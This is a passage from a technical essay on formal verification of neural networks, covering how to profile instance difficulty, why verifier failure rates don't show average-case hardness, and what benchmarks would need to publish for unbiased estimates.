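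We can calculate all five quantities by hand for the two-unit network with the condition y ≤ 4.5. The maximum output is 4, so the minimum margin is 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 6 on the output, and therefore a margin of −1.5 and a gap of (0.5 + 1.5)/0.5 = 4. One of the two neurons is unstable, so the unstable fraction is ½. The output's gradient is (2, 0) in half of the box and (1, 1) in the other half, so the local complexity is log 2, or about 0.69, and the effective dimension is the average of 1 and 2, or 1.5.

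Real instances can have far larger interval gaps and effective dimensions. The last 16 instances of one MNIST benchmark had interval gaps above 200,000. In oval21, seven instances that at most two verifiers could certify had effective dimensions above 1,000. The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small, possibly because splitting along a few inputs then resolves most of the uncertainty. Counting unstable neurons is therefore not enough to predict verification time.

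The profile describes an instance in terms that suit existing verifiers and does not measure its inherent difficulty. Two of its five numbers use interval arithmetic, so rewriting a network with Relusplitter can change them even though the function stays the same. Troxell and colleagues chose the five partly because other candidates correlated less well with the running times and timeouts of current tools, and they do not claim that these are the only predictors of running time.

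### Difficulty for one program and for all algorithms

A verifier's failure rate measures how hard the instances are for that program, whereas average-case hardness concerns every algorithm within the time bound. Even a very high failure rate doesn't show that the instances are hard on average, because adding a new method to the same program might solve most of them.

Running five verifiers side by side is itself an algorithm, which settles every instance that any of them settles and takes at most five times as long as the fastest one. On the pairs of opposed neurons, it would solve all 14 instances, although Marabou by itself solved only two. A measured failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate of the best possible algorithm, and no experiment with existing tools can give a lower limit.

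Constructed instances are especially weak evidence of inherent hardness. A program could look for neurons with opposite weights, add their inputs and immediately obtain the proof. SAT ReLU has the same weakness at its current size. A modern SAT solver can solve a random formula with 100 variables in well under a second, so a verifier that recovered the formula from the weights could pass it to such a solver. These families can still show which methods a verifier lacks.

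The available tools also change quickly. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 instances. A benchmark on which most tools fail one year may be easy for a new tool the next, even if the distribution hasn't changed.

### What a benchmark would have to publish

To estimate an average-case quantity, a benchmark would need to publish the population it samples from and the probability with which each instance was selected. If N is the size of the population and pᵢ the probability that instance i enters the benchmark, an unbiased estimate of the failure rate is

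(1/N) × (sum of 1/pᵢ over the benchmark instances on which the verifier fails).

In Challenging Certified Training, for example, verification of the wide CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 timed out on 1,433 of 10,000 pictures. The benchmark includes three of these, so each represents about 478. If a new verifier solved one of the three, and everything the old one had solved, the estimated timeout rate would fall from 14.3% to 9.6%. Three instances are far too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation is valid. Ladner and colleagues do not give the number of pictures in each range of running times for the other groups, so readers cannot calculate those groups' weights from the report.

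Instances that a filter always removes have pᵢ = 0, so weighting the remaining instances cannot account for them. The benchmark should therefore report how many were removed, which method settled each one and how long it took. A verifier that lacks that method would have to run on a random sample of the removed instances.

An estimate for a training pipeline, rather than a few fixed networks, also requires the programs that generate the networks and properties. Anyone could then draw fresh instances with new random seeds, so developers couldn't tune their tools to a known list. These programs should take a size parameter n and specify how the radius changes with it. If the radius stays fixed while the typical critical radius shrinks, larger networks could appear easier only because most instances have become unsafe. For the same reason, reports should separate results for safe instances,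 unsafe instances and timeouts.

Finally, the benchmark should publish the full distribution of running times, with time limits long enough to show how quickly the share of unsolved instances falls. Suppose that 10% remain unsolved after 10 seconds and 5% after 1,000 seconds. The share would then be falling roughly as T^(−0.15), where T is the time limit, and would reach 2.5% at about 100,000 seconds if the trend continued. Measurements at several network sizes could show whether the exponent (0.15 here) stays above some fixed positive value as the networks grow, as average polynomial time requires, or shrinks towards zero.
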